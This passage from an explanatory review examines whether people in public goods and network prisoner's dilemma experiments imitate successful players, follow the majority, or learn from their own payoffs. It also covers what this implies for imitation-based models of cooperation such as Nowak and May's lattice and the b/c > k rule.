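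The results from the large groups also do not fit a simple version of own-payoff learning, in which people learn faster whenever the cost of giving is easier to see. If contributions vary independently, the correlation between a player's contribution and payoff is −0.67 in the groups of 100 and −0.95 in the group of 1,000, so people in the larger group should have noticed more easily that giving cost them money. The estimate from Burton-Chellew and West's 237 games implies that their contributions should have fallen about 0.7 percentage points a round faster. But average contributions in the group of 1,000 were indistinguishable from those in the group of 100 that received the same information, and they fell more slowly than in typical small-group experiments. One group of each size is not much evidence, though, and holding rounds a day apart may affect learning.

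### Imitation or profit?

Pereda concludes that people in these games "might prefer imitation and convergence behaviours over profit optimisation". The abstract omits the "might". The model cannot support either version, because its players cannot pursue profit. A good match would show only that a rule without payoffs can reproduce the pattern, not that people considered the payoffs and preferred to follow the group.

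The match is also loose. Pereda took the starting beliefs, and version C's share of players who never change, from the same experiment, then judged the resemblance by comparing patterns of contributions. Pereda did not fit a rule that includes payoffs, which might have matched equally well.

People who imitate may still be trying to earn more. Someone unsure which choice earns the most could follow the majority in the hope that others know better. To find out whether people prefer imitation to profit, researchers have to observe choices where following the majority and copying high earners lead to different actions. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* compared these rules in an online social dilemma and found that contributions fit copying successful players better than conformity, though the effect was small.

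## When people copy others, do they copy the successful or the majority?

Copying the successful and copying the majority lead to different choices only when the most common choice is not the one that pays best. Suppose each member of a group of four has 20 tokens, and every token given to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to each member. If three members give 15 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the three contributors earn 23 tokens each and the free-rider earns 38. Following the majority would then lead the free-rider to give 15, while copying the best earner would lead the three contributors to give nothing.

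This comparison becomes less useful as a game goes on. Once three members give nothing and one still gives 15, that person would stop whether they copied the most successful member or the majority. Because contributions usually fall, the informative rounds tend to come early. Even in those rounds, a player who gives nothing among generous groupmates may just be selfish, and a contributor who stops may have learned from their own payoffs. Researchers get better evidence if they control what players see or record what players choose to look at.

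### Showing players who did well

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017), in *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, varied what people learned about others in public goods games where each player could give up to 20 units. Information about others never raised contributions and usually lowered them. Herding gives no reason to expect this overall decline, because it should pull low contributors up as well as high contributors down. Contributions were lowest when players could see what successful people had done, and Burton-Chellew and colleagues conclude that players preferred copying successful people to copying common behaviour.

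A supplementary figure shows that by the last round, the median contribution was below 3 units in every treatment with information and zero in five of the eight social learning treatments. Each of those eight had only 24 participants, so differences between individual treatments are uncertain.

In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) list four studies in which people who saw others' payoffs seemed to copy the successful and became less generous. One is a 2021 experiment by Burton-Chellew and D'Amico. The four studies come from three research teams, so the pattern does not depend on one laboratory.

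These results leave some doubt about whether people are copying anyone. Someone who sees that the best earner gave nothing may imitate that person, or may realise that giving costs money and give less from then on. We could tell the difference if a generous player sometimes earned the most, but under the usual payoff formula the lowest contributor in a group always does.

### Letting players choose what to look at

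Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) ran an experiment in Groningen, reported in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, in which they added a random amount to every payoff, so payoffs depended partly on luck. In the first part, 200 people played in groups of five and chose between cooperating and defecting for 20 rounds. They also played two other group games, one of coordination and one of evasion.

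Before each decision, players could pay 2 points, worth 2 euro cents, to see up to four pieces of information. Each piece was one groupmate's earlier choice or earlier payoff. Four pieces were enough to see the choices of all four groupmates, or both the choice and the payoff of two groupmates. Almost 87% of requests took one of these two forms.

Most people who requested information looked more at others' choices than at their payoffs. Of the 145 people who requested information in all three games, 69 looked mainly at choices in every game and 23 mainly at payoffs. The other 53 varied from game to game. So 63% were consistent. If everyone had picked at random in each game, with a two-thirds chance of looking mainly at choices, about a third would have been consistent.

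The random payoffs may have made people more inclined to look at choices. According to *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, outside cooperative settings people use information about how common a choice is only when payoff information is unreliable. People may also look at their groupmates' choices to predict what the group will do next, without intending to copy anyone. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, participants in a learning task that was not a social dilemma preferred to learn from partners who performed well, and those with this preference also imitated more.

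About a month later, van den Berg and colleagues put 160 of the same people into new groups according to whether they had looked up others' choices or payoffs. The 16 groups of people who looked at choices cooperated significantly more than the 8 groups of people who looked at payoffs (p = 0.013), and 8 mixed groups fell in between. Researchers can't assign people a learning style at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first round, before anyone had seen others' choices or payoffs, 36% of one type and 35% of the other cooperated. This suggests the two types were similarly cooperative at the start, but the standard errors are large enough that the true difference could be nearly 20 percentage points.

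### What players did with the information

Players who had looked up payoffs were more likely to switch if somebody had earned more with the opposite choice, as in the Brussels experiment in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*. But people tended to stay with their own choice when the opposite one had earned only slightly more.

The effect was equally strong in cooperators and defectors, so defectors moved towards cooperation when a cooperator had been lucky. People who had only learned that defection earns more would not do this. It is therefore better evidence of copying than a defector's decision to keep defecting, which is consistent with almost any rule. However, the payoff gap also depends on the player's own payoff. An unlucky defector sees a larger gap, and might switch only because of their own bad result. A regression with own payoffs and groupmates' payoffs as separate predictors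 would help to distinguish copying from learning from one's own results.

People who had just paid to see their groupmates' choices showed moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their groupmates had cooperated. After defecting, they switched to cooperation 35% of the time, however many groupmates had cooperated. Simple herders would not behave this way, but as on the grids, herding and own-payoff learning may have cancelled out after defection. Some defectors may also have looked up choices to find out whether there was still anyone to exploit.

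Defectors who looked up nothing switched to cooperation only 16% of the time. People may look up information when they are already thinking of changing, so this doesn't show that seeing others' choices encourages cooperation.

Van den Berg and colleagues simulated groups whose members followed simplified versions of these responses, to check whether the responses could explain the difference between the real groups. As in the real groups, simulated players who looked at payoffs cooperated less.

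Neighbour-payoff coefficients may also be small because people seldom check how successful others are. In the Groningen data, players looked up information before only about 36% of their decisions in the social dilemma. Across both parts of the experiment, they made roughly 6,800 decisions after the first round, and they had just seen the payoff of someone who had made the opposite choice in only about 550 of these, or 8%. A regression on all the decisions would dilute the effect of those payoffs to about a twelfth of its size, so the coefficient could be small even if people copy the successful quite readily. Kirchkamp and Nagel displayed neighbours' payoffs automatically, but their players still had to attend to them.

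Studies can also miss imitation when people differ in whom they copy. Van den Berg and colleagues mention a study of a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages, which found support for neither conformity nor copying the successful. They object that its analysis assumed everyone learned in the same way. It could therefore have missed imitation if some people copied the majority and others copied the successful.

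### Showing the average and the best earner together

Players in Groningen had to choose between complete information about choices and partial information about payoffs. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* describes an experiment without this trade-off. Groups of four played six rounds online, and each person could give up to 10 units to a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared equally. In about half the groups, everyone got nothing in any round where the total fell below 10.

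Of the 286 participants, 129 had free access to three facts: the group's average contribution, the highest earner's contribution, and the contribution of the person who had won a quiz before the game. The study included the quiz winner's contribution to test whether people copy those with prestige. The other 157 participants saw none of this information.

The researchers fitted eight models, one for each combination of the three influences, and weighted them by how well each should predict new data. Models that included the highest earner's contribution received 69% of the total weight, while those that included the group average received 10%. But the best model received only 34%, and the model with none of the three influences received 14%, so the evidence that people copied the highest earner is weak, while the evidence against conformity is somewhat stronger.

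Neither kind of copying can have mattered much in this experiment, because contributions hardly changed from round to round and only 28% of those who answered a question about the information said they had used it. Still, people seem to have contributed less when they had access to it. In the ordinary version of the game, the model's estimate of the average contribution is 4.9 units with the information and 6.1 without it.

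### The same behaviour from different sources

In all these games, the highest earner and the majority usually behave differently, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to who did something or to what was done. Watson and colleagues separated these influences by inventing the information participants received about others. Online participants could spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three points for each point spent. Some first read that most earlier participants had done one of three things: raised their partner's score, lowered it or left it alone. Others read the same thing about the highest earner.

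Watson and colleagues expected the highest earner to have more influence, but found no difference between the two sources. Participants were less generous after reading about spite than after reading about generosity, so they did respond to what they read.

This counts against a general preference for copying successful people, but it is a weaker test of whether people copy successful choices. Participants had to give up points to raise or lower a partner's score, so the highest earner could not have got ahead by doing either. A participant who wanted to earn more therefore had nothing to learn from what the highest earner did. Each participant also read about only one source, so nobody had to choose between following the majority and following the highest earner.

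### Is it conformity or reciprocity?

People who give more because their groupmates gave more may be conforming or returning a favour. An experimenter can separate these motives by showing players what another group contributed. That group's contributions do not affect the players' earnings, and players cannot repay them by giving more to their own group, so reciprocity gives them no reason to react.

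Watson and colleagues' *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports that participants in a 2017 study by Romano and Balliet became more altruistic after observing altruistic members of another group. It also describes people conforming to an outside group's donations, but adds that direct reciprocity influenced them more. People therefore do conform, but conformity probably accounts for less than half of their response to their own groupmates. Under the assumptions used earlier, herding and conditional cooperation together account for at most about 13.5 percentage points on the Plön grids. If reciprocity is the stronger influence there as well, herding would account for less than 7 of those points.

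### Why groups whose members grow alike need not be herding

Members of a group tend to give more similar amounts as they play together. Nielsen and Pfattheicher (2024), in *Separating individual and group-level cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, measured this in ten datasets, with 4,556 people in 1,003 groups. They used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in contributions that each group's average predicts. It is zero if groupmates are no more alike than strangers, and 100% if groupmates always give the same amount as each other.

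In eight of the ten datasets, the correlation started near zero and then rose. It typically levelled off at between 20% and 50% around the fifth round. For the seventh round of a new game with four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, Nielsen and Pfattheicher would expect about 20%, with a prediction interval from below zero to 49%. The rest of the variation comes partly from personality, but also from measurement error and from people who deliberately do the opposite of their group.

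If everyone copied the best earner in their group, who is the lowest contributor, all members would contribute the same amount after one round, and the correlation between groupmates' contributions would be 100%. If everyone copied a random groupmate in every round, the correlation in groups of four would reach 72% after five rounds of copying and 90% after nine. Neither rule fits the data, in which the correlation was far from 100% even after 30 or 50 rounds.

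Conditional cooperation fits better. Suppose each person gives a fixed personal amount plus 0.425 times the average contribution of the other three, the slope Fischbacher and Gächter measured. If people differ only in their personal amounts, and we ignore the limits on contributions, the correlation between members' contributions in groups of four will settle at 42%. Random variation from round to round would lower that figure. Conformists with the same slope would produce the same correlation, so we can't use it to distinguish them from conditional cooperators.

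Groupmates can also become alike without influencing one another. Nielsen and Pfattheicher point out that a group of selfish players who independently decide to free-ride will raise the correlation. Punishment also raises it, but players who give more to avoid punishment are responding to a threat rather than following the crowd. In one dataset, it averaged 58% in games where players could punish groupmates and 29% in games where they could not.

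Regressions that track whether individuals move towards their group's average have a different problem, because people can move that way without copying anyone. Another supplementary figure shows that, among the 288 people who received no information in the 2017 experiment, those who had given less than their groupmates tended to give more next time, even though they had never seen their groupmates' contributions. Someone who has just given nothing can only give nothing again or give more, and someone who gave unusually little by chance will probably give more next time.

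This effect can be large. Suppose four players choose their contributions at random in every round. If we regress each player's change in contribution on the difference between their last contribution and the average of the other three, the slope will be −0.75. Players will seem to close three quarters of the gap, although none of them is reacting to anything. The intraclass correlation avoids this error because random choices don't make groupmates more alike than strangers.

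Comparing different kinds of feedback is more informative than looking at convergence alone. Nielsen and Pfattheicher made this comparison using data from Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment.

| Feedback | Average intraclass correlation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each groupmate's contribution | 25.5% | 17.3% to 32.7% |
| Group's average contribution | 10.6% | 1.4% to 19.4% |
| Own payoff only | 11.8% | 0.3% to 21.4% |
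| None | 11.9% | −1.6% to 23.9% |

Players without feedback could not influence one another, so their 11.9% must come from chance or existing similarities. Groups that saw only their average were no more alike than groups without feedback. If people follow their group's average, whether from conformity or from reciprocity, we would expect these groups to be more alike, because the average was all they needed to know.

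Groupmates became noticeably more alike only when they saw one another's individual contributions. They could then see both the most common contribution and the lowest one, which earns the most, so either herding or copying the best earner could explain the convergence.

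## What becomes of models that rely on imitation?

In many models of cooperation on networks, cooperators survive because players copy successful neighbours. People seem to do this only weakly. This problem for the models is less serious because networks can also help cooperators when players follow certain rules that ignore neighbours' payoffs.

### How a cluster of cooperators grows

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known of these models in 1992. As May describes it in *Necessity and Chance*, players occupy the squares of a large board and either cooperate or defect. Each plays a prisoner's dilemma with their eight neighbours and with themselves, which makes sense if a "player" is a group that holds a territory. Two cooperators score 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator scores $T$, which is more than 1, and all other scores are 0. Everyone then adopts the choice of the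 highest scorer among themselves and their eight neighbours.

Suppose four cooperators form a two-by-two block in a population of defectors.

| Player | Cooperators they play with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the block | 4, including themselves | 4 |
| Defector beside the block | 2 | 2T |
| Defector diagonally off a corner | 1 | T |
| Defector farther away | 0 | 0 |

If $T=1.9$, no defector scores more than 3.8. All 12 defectors who touch the block see a cooperator with a score of 4, so they switch, and the block grows from 4 cooperators to 16. If $T$ is above 2, the defectors beside the block score more than 4, and all four cooperators switch to defection.

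Blocks of defectors can grow too. A defector at the corner of a large block plays with five cooperators and scores $5T$, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators scores 9. Defection therefore spreads from the corners when $T$ is above 1.8. When $T$ is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors grow into each other. May reports that the pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators stays close to 32% from almost any starting point.

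This result depends on players comparing their neighbours' scores. If everyone instead copies a random neighbour, each of the four cooperators keeps cooperating with probability 3/8. Each of the eight defectors beside the block switches with probability 2/8, and each of the four at its corners with probability 1/8. The expected number of cooperators in the next round is therefore still $1.5+2+0.5=4$, whatever the value of $T$. If everyone follows the majority of their neighbours, the block disappears in one round, because five of each cooperator's eight neighbours defect.

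### Why the benefit has to exceed the cost times the number of neighbours

A later result gives a simple condition for cooperation on networks where everyone has $k$ neighbours. With a cost $c$ and a benefit $b$ per neighbour, cooperation is favoured when

$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

"Favoured" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* attributes the condition to Ohtsuki and colleagues, who derived it in 2006 for large networks where payoffs only slightly influence copying.

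The condition also assumes a particular way of copying, which *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes. A randomly chosen player ignores their own payoff and copies a neighbour, favouring those who earned more. Biologists call this death-birth updating because it also describes neighbours competing to replace an individual who has died.

Copying makes nearby players alike, so cooperators tend to have cooperating neighbours. Suppose a cooperator and a defector share a neighbour who is about to copy one of them. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. That extra neighbour adds $b$ to the cooperator's payoff, while cooperating costs $ck$. The cooperator therefore earns more, and is more likely to be copied, if $b > ck$.

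Small changes to the copying rule alter the condition. According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, the ratio must exceed $k+2$ if players include their own payoff in the comparison. Under birth-death updating, where a successful player reproduces first and then replaces a random neighbour, defection always prevails.

Small networks also need a higher ratio. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, give the threshold for $N$ players as

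$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^{*} = \frac{k(N-2)}{N-2k}.$$

With 24 players, a typical size for an experiment, the ratio must exceed 2.2 for two neighbours, 5.5 for four and 11 for six.

### What happens when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs?

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, compared seven updating rules in simulations of 1,000 players with about ten neighbours each. Players were on a lattice, were on a scale-free network, where a few players have very many neighbours, or got random new neighbours every round. All were moody conditional cooperators, described by three numbers. One was their chance of cooperating after they had defected, and the other two set how their chance after cooperating depended on their neighbours. The updating rule determined how these numbers changed.

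| Updating rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs | Final cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful neighbours (four versions) | Yes | Depends on the network, often zero when neighbours change |
| Copying a random neighbour | No | Close to the starting level on average |
| Best response | No | Zero on every network |
| Reinforcement learning | No | About 30% on every network |

Only reinforcement learning reproduced both the cooperation rates in the large human experiments and stable moody conditional cooperation. The simulated players' three parameters settled close to the values estimated from people.

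A rough calculation shows where the 30% comes from. In these simulations, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator loses 0.5. The players aspire to 0.5 per neighbour. If 28% of players cooperate, an average cooperator loses 0.08 per neighbour and an average defector earns 0.42. Both fall short of 0.5, so cooperators become less likely to cooperate and defectors become more likely to. These two changes cancel out at about 28% if each player has a single probability of cooperating and follows the learning rule that Ezaki and colleagues used. The calculation does not depend on who is linked to whom, which is why the network makes little difference.

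Cimini and Sánchez conclude that many of the rules in the theoretical literature "simply do not apply to the behaviour of human subjects", but their simulations do not justify such a broad claim. They tested each rule separately, so they did not rule out that people mostly learn from their own payoffs and sometimes copy others, as in the mixed model by Hou and colleagues. The simulated players were also moody conditional cooperators from the start, so the simulations can explain why the three numbers settle where they do, but not why people respond to their neighbours in this way. The simulations also ran for 10,000 rounds, while people in the experiments played about 50.

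In one exception, networks matter even though players don't use their neighbours' payoffs. When the reinforcement learners' aspiration level was below the payoff from mutual defection, cooperation could survive on fixed networks but disappeared when neighbours changed every round. Cimini and Sánchez call such low aspirations questionable, but Ezaki and colleagues needed aspirations in that range for learners who use only their own payoffs to resemble human conditional cooperators.

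### Do real people cooperate more on networks?

Early experiments found no benefit from fixed networks, but Rand and colleagues point out that most of them used payoffs for which the theory predicts none. Some games do not divide neatly into a benefit and a cost. For these, Rand and colleagues use a general version of the ratio,

$$\frac{R+T-P-S}{T+P-R-S},$$

where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation and $P$ from mutual defection, and $T$ and $S$ are what a defector and a cooperator earn when they meet. The table compares this ratio with the threshold for each network's size.

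| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio needed | Stable cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7.0 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel's circle | 18 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | No |
| Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 | No |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.7 | 4.0 | No |
| Yale | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Online, two neighbours | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Online, four neighbours | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Yes |

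Rand and colleagues count Kirchkamp and Nagel's circle as meeting the condition, because 5 is more than 4. But the circle falls short once we account for its size, which is another reason why the collapse of cooperation there is weak evidence against the theory. Rand and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the collapse, which is that Kirchkamp and Nagel did not tell players the payoffs in advance. Players may have switched often to learn how the game worked, which would have broken up clusters.

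The Zaragoza experiment, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran in 2012 with high-school students, is a real exception. Besides the lattice, they used a heterogeneous network with an average of 3.13 neighbours, where some theories predict even more cooperation because others copy the well-connected players. Cooperation declined on both networks and was no higher on the heterogeneous one. But there was only one group on each network, so Rand and colleagues count the experiment as two independent observations. They also suggest that teenagers may experiment more than older players.

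Rand and colleagues' own experiments (the last three rows of the table) support the theory. At Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds on rings. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and fell when the experimenters reshuffled everyone each round. The difference in the second half of the game was significant (p = 0.039), but it comes from only 13 sessions.

The online experiment was larger, with 1,163 people who played 15 rounds. Rand and colleagues combined ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four and six neighbours, and ran four sessions of each combination. After an initial fall, cooperation stabilised where the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours and kept falling elsewhere. Cooperation in the final round was higher where this condition held (p = 0.002), and remained higher after they controlled for the ratio (p = 0.047). Clusters of cooperators formed only where the condition held,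 and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation declined in reshuffled versions of the same games.

### Does stable cooperation on a ring require imitation?

Everyone in these experiments saw their neighbours' payoffs, so comparing fixed with reshuffled neighbours does not show whether people used that information. Rand and colleagues suggest that people might cooperate as long as their payoff does not fall below zero. The table gives the payoff, in points, of a cooperator with exactly one cooperating neighbour.

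| Neighbours | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | −40 | −20 | 0 |

The payoff is positive only where the ratio exceeds the number of neighbours. Where it does, a person who is content with any profit could keep cooperating next to a single other cooperator, without comparing payoffs with anyone. The two would stay together on a fixed ring, but with reshuffling, cooperators would sometimes end up alone among defectors, lose points and stop cooperating. Cimini and Sánchez found that fixed networks help even reinforcement learners when they have low aspirations of this kind.

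However, breaking even does not explain the condition exactly. With six neighbours and a ratio of 4, a cooperator needs at least two cooperating neighbours to avoid a loss. If 60% of people cooperate at random, 96% of cooperators have that many. With two neighbours and the same ratio, a cooperator needs at least one, and 84% have one. People who only wanted to break even should therefore have found it easier to keep cooperating with six neighbours. The theory predicts the opposite, and cooperation fell in the games that did not meet its condition.

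Reciprocity gives the right threshold if cooperating leads one neighbour on average to cooperate, as in the earlier calculation for Hou and colleagues' trials. The decline of cooperation in other experiments with fixed neighbours does not rule out this explanation, because their ratios were mostly too low for such reciprocity to make cooperating profitable.

The clearest evidence that people did more than imitate comes from cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated, and who therefore had no defector to copy. They switched to defection 14.1% of the time when the condition failed, but only 5.1% when it held (p = 0.010). No rule of copying neighbours can produce these switches or explain why they were rarer when the condition held. People may have been more satisfied with mutual cooperation when it paid well. In a fully cooperative neighbourhood, defecting raises a player's payoff by 100%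 if the ratio is 2 but by only 20% if it is 6.

The lower rate of experimentation also helps imitation sustain cooperation. Rand and colleagues calculate that 5.1% random switching raises the required ratio to 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, but the ratios in their experiment were still higher. Imitation could therefore have contributed to the stable cooperation, but the experiment does not show that it was necessary.

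### Giving a player's own success more weight

Regressions usually give own payoffs more weight than neighbours' payoffs, so one way to make imitation models more realistic is to weight the payoffs similarly. Wang and colleagues give a player's own success a weight $\theta$ and divide the remaining $1-\theta$ equally among $s$ neighbours whose payoffs the player can see. The player copies one of these neighbours or keeps their own current choice, with probabilities that depend on the weighted payoffs.

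For a large network, their threshold simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^{*} = k + \frac{2\theta s(k-1)}{(1-\theta)(s-1)}.$$

The table shows the result for players with four neighbours.

| Weight on own success | Ratio needed if players see all four neighbours | Ratio needed if they see two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 7 |
| 50% | 12 | 16 |
| 80% | 36 | 52 |

Own success matters so much because it makes defectors next to cooperators reluctant to switch. Such a defector has just benefited from the cooperator and often earns more. Players who ignore their own payoffs compare only their neighbours with one another, so a defector's own high payoff no longer discourages switching. If players can see just one neighbour and weigh that neighbour's payoff equally with their own, cooperation is never favoured.

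The change makes stable cooperation in the online experiment harder to explain by imitation. In a network of 24 people with four neighbours each and a ratio of 6, imitation favours cooperation under the full formula only if own success has a weight below about 3%. With two neighbours, the limit is 25% for a ratio of 4 and 40% for a ratio of 6. These limits describe which choice eventually takes over when payoffs have little influence, so they do not strictly predict what happens in 15 rounds. Still, a model in which cooperation depends on people almost ignoring their own payoffs is hard to reconcile with Kirchkamp and Nagel's regression.

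Wang and colleagues report an apparent exception for public goods games in which each player organises a group with all their neighbours. If few of a player's neighbours are neighbours of one another, giving own success more weight can make cooperation easier. By their formula, though, this can happen only in networks with fewer than $(k^2+k+2)/2$ players, where $k$ is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours each, the network must have fewer than 11 players. In larger networks, giving own success more weight makes cooperation harder in these games too.

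The model also leaves out much of what own-payoff learning involves. In the model, a player who is doing badly becomes more likely to copy a neighbour, but cannot try a choice that no neighbour has made. People regularly make such choices, for example when they stop cooperating although all their neighbours cooperate.

### Adding social influence

Other models keep payoff-based imitation but also let players follow their neighbours for social reasons. Allen, Skeldon and Hoyle (2018), in *Social influence preserves cooperative strategies in the conditional cooperator public goods game*, simulated 500 conditional cooperators. Each player $i$ contributes $a_i$ times the group's previous average, up to a maximum of 1. Usually, players move their $a_i$ towards that of a neighbour who earned more. In 10% of updates, they instead move it towards the average among their social contacts, whatever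 those contacts earned.

In the standard game without conditional strategies, contributions survived only when the marginal per capita return was above about 0.7. Conditional strategies lowered this threshold to 0.2, and adding social influence lowered it to 0.05. At a return of 0.05, each token contributed in a group of five returns only a quarter of a token to the whole group. The simulated players were therefore still contributing when everyone would have been better off if nobody did. Social influence seems to have preserved their initial habits instead of helping them find a profitable way to cooperate.

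Those habits were very generous, since the starting values of $a_i$ ranged from 0 to 5 and the average player therefore wanted to give 2.5 times what the group had given. Fischbacher and Gächter's players raised their contributions by only 0.425 tokens for each token that others gave. When Allen and colleagues started with values between 0 and 2, social influence made little difference at low returns and slightly reduced contributions at high ones. The model supports the idea that following others can preserve cooperation, but it does not show that cooperation would last among people as cautious as those in experiments.

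Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, combine payoffs and conformity within each decision. A player looks at a random neighbour and copies them with a probability that depends on how much more the neighbour earned and on the share of the player's neighbourhood, including the player, that makes the same choice as the neighbour. Each player has their own weight for these two factors.

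On a circle, a lone defector surrounded by cooperators always earns more than they do, so payoff-based imitation never converts this player, but conformity can. If the player has four cooperating neighbours and gives payoffs 91% of the weight and conformity the other 9%, the chance of switching is $0.09\times 0.8$, or about 7% a round. In the simulations, even this weak conformity removed the last defectors when contributions were multiplied by 4 or more, which is a return of at least 0.8 per unit contributed in groups of five.

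Conformity had almost no effect on average cooperation in small-world networks, which are circles with a few links rewired at random, but it often reduced cooperation on scale-free networks. Without conformity, well-connected cooperators on scale-free networks earn a lot and rarely copy their poorer neighbours. Conformity can lead them to copy a defecting majority, and others may then copy them.

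The human evidence supports the general idea of mixed influences more strongly than the specific mixture in this model. Conformity in the model spreads cooperation and defection equally well, but in Boosey's experiment low contributions spread more easily than high ones. The simulations also start with half of the players cooperating, can run for millions of rounds, and give players no way to try a choice that has died out. People keep experimenting, so they are unlikely to settle permanently on full cooperation or full defection.

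### Cooperation from learning alone

A model can also leave out imitation altogether. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) simulated groups of 2 to 1,000 players who used deep Q-learning. In this method, a neural network estimates the total future payoff of each action in each situation, and the player usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. The players knew their own last choice and the share of others who had cooperated, but never saw anyone else's payoff.

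Cooperation rose with group size and with the marginal per capita return, but levelled off at around 50%. Other players' choices make it harder to learn that cooperating earns less, which is also how Burton-Chellew and West explain why cooperation declines more slowly in larger groups and at higher returns. With a return of 0.5, defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating, but in a group of 20, the choices of the other 19 can change a player's payoff by up to 9.5. The estimated values of the two actions become so similar that small errors determine which one a player picks, and players in effect choose at random.

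Slow learning has better support from public goods experiments than most of the imitation models do. But Tamura and Morita began to measure cooperation only after their simulated players had played 200 rounds, and people often play only ten. In groups of three, the simulated players cooperated less than people usually do. Slow learning may explain why people keep contributing in large groups, but it leaves much of their giving in small ones unexplained.

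### Which assumptions fit people's behaviour?

The Brussels experiment fits reasonably well with the assumption that payoffs have only a small influence on whom people copy, but not with the assumption that people ignore their own payoffs when they reconsider their choices. In Wang and colleagues' model, giving even a modest weight to own success makes cooperation much harder to sustain. Models meant to describe people should therefore include own-payoff learning and experimentation, and treat copying as one influence among several.

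The aspiration level may matter as much as the choice between learning and imitation. Reinforcement learners with moderate aspirations cooperate equally on every network, while those with low aspirations can benefit from fixed neighbours. If people's aspirations differed between the Zaragoza and online experiments, this could reconcile the results, but neither experiment measured aspirations.

Models in which individuals copy the successful remain useful for biological evolution, where payoff represents number of offspring. An organism with more offspring spreads its behaviour without others having to notice its success. Cimini and Sánchez mention an experiment in which bacteria cooperated more in a spatial structure, and suggest that bacteria may follow more imitative strategies than people.
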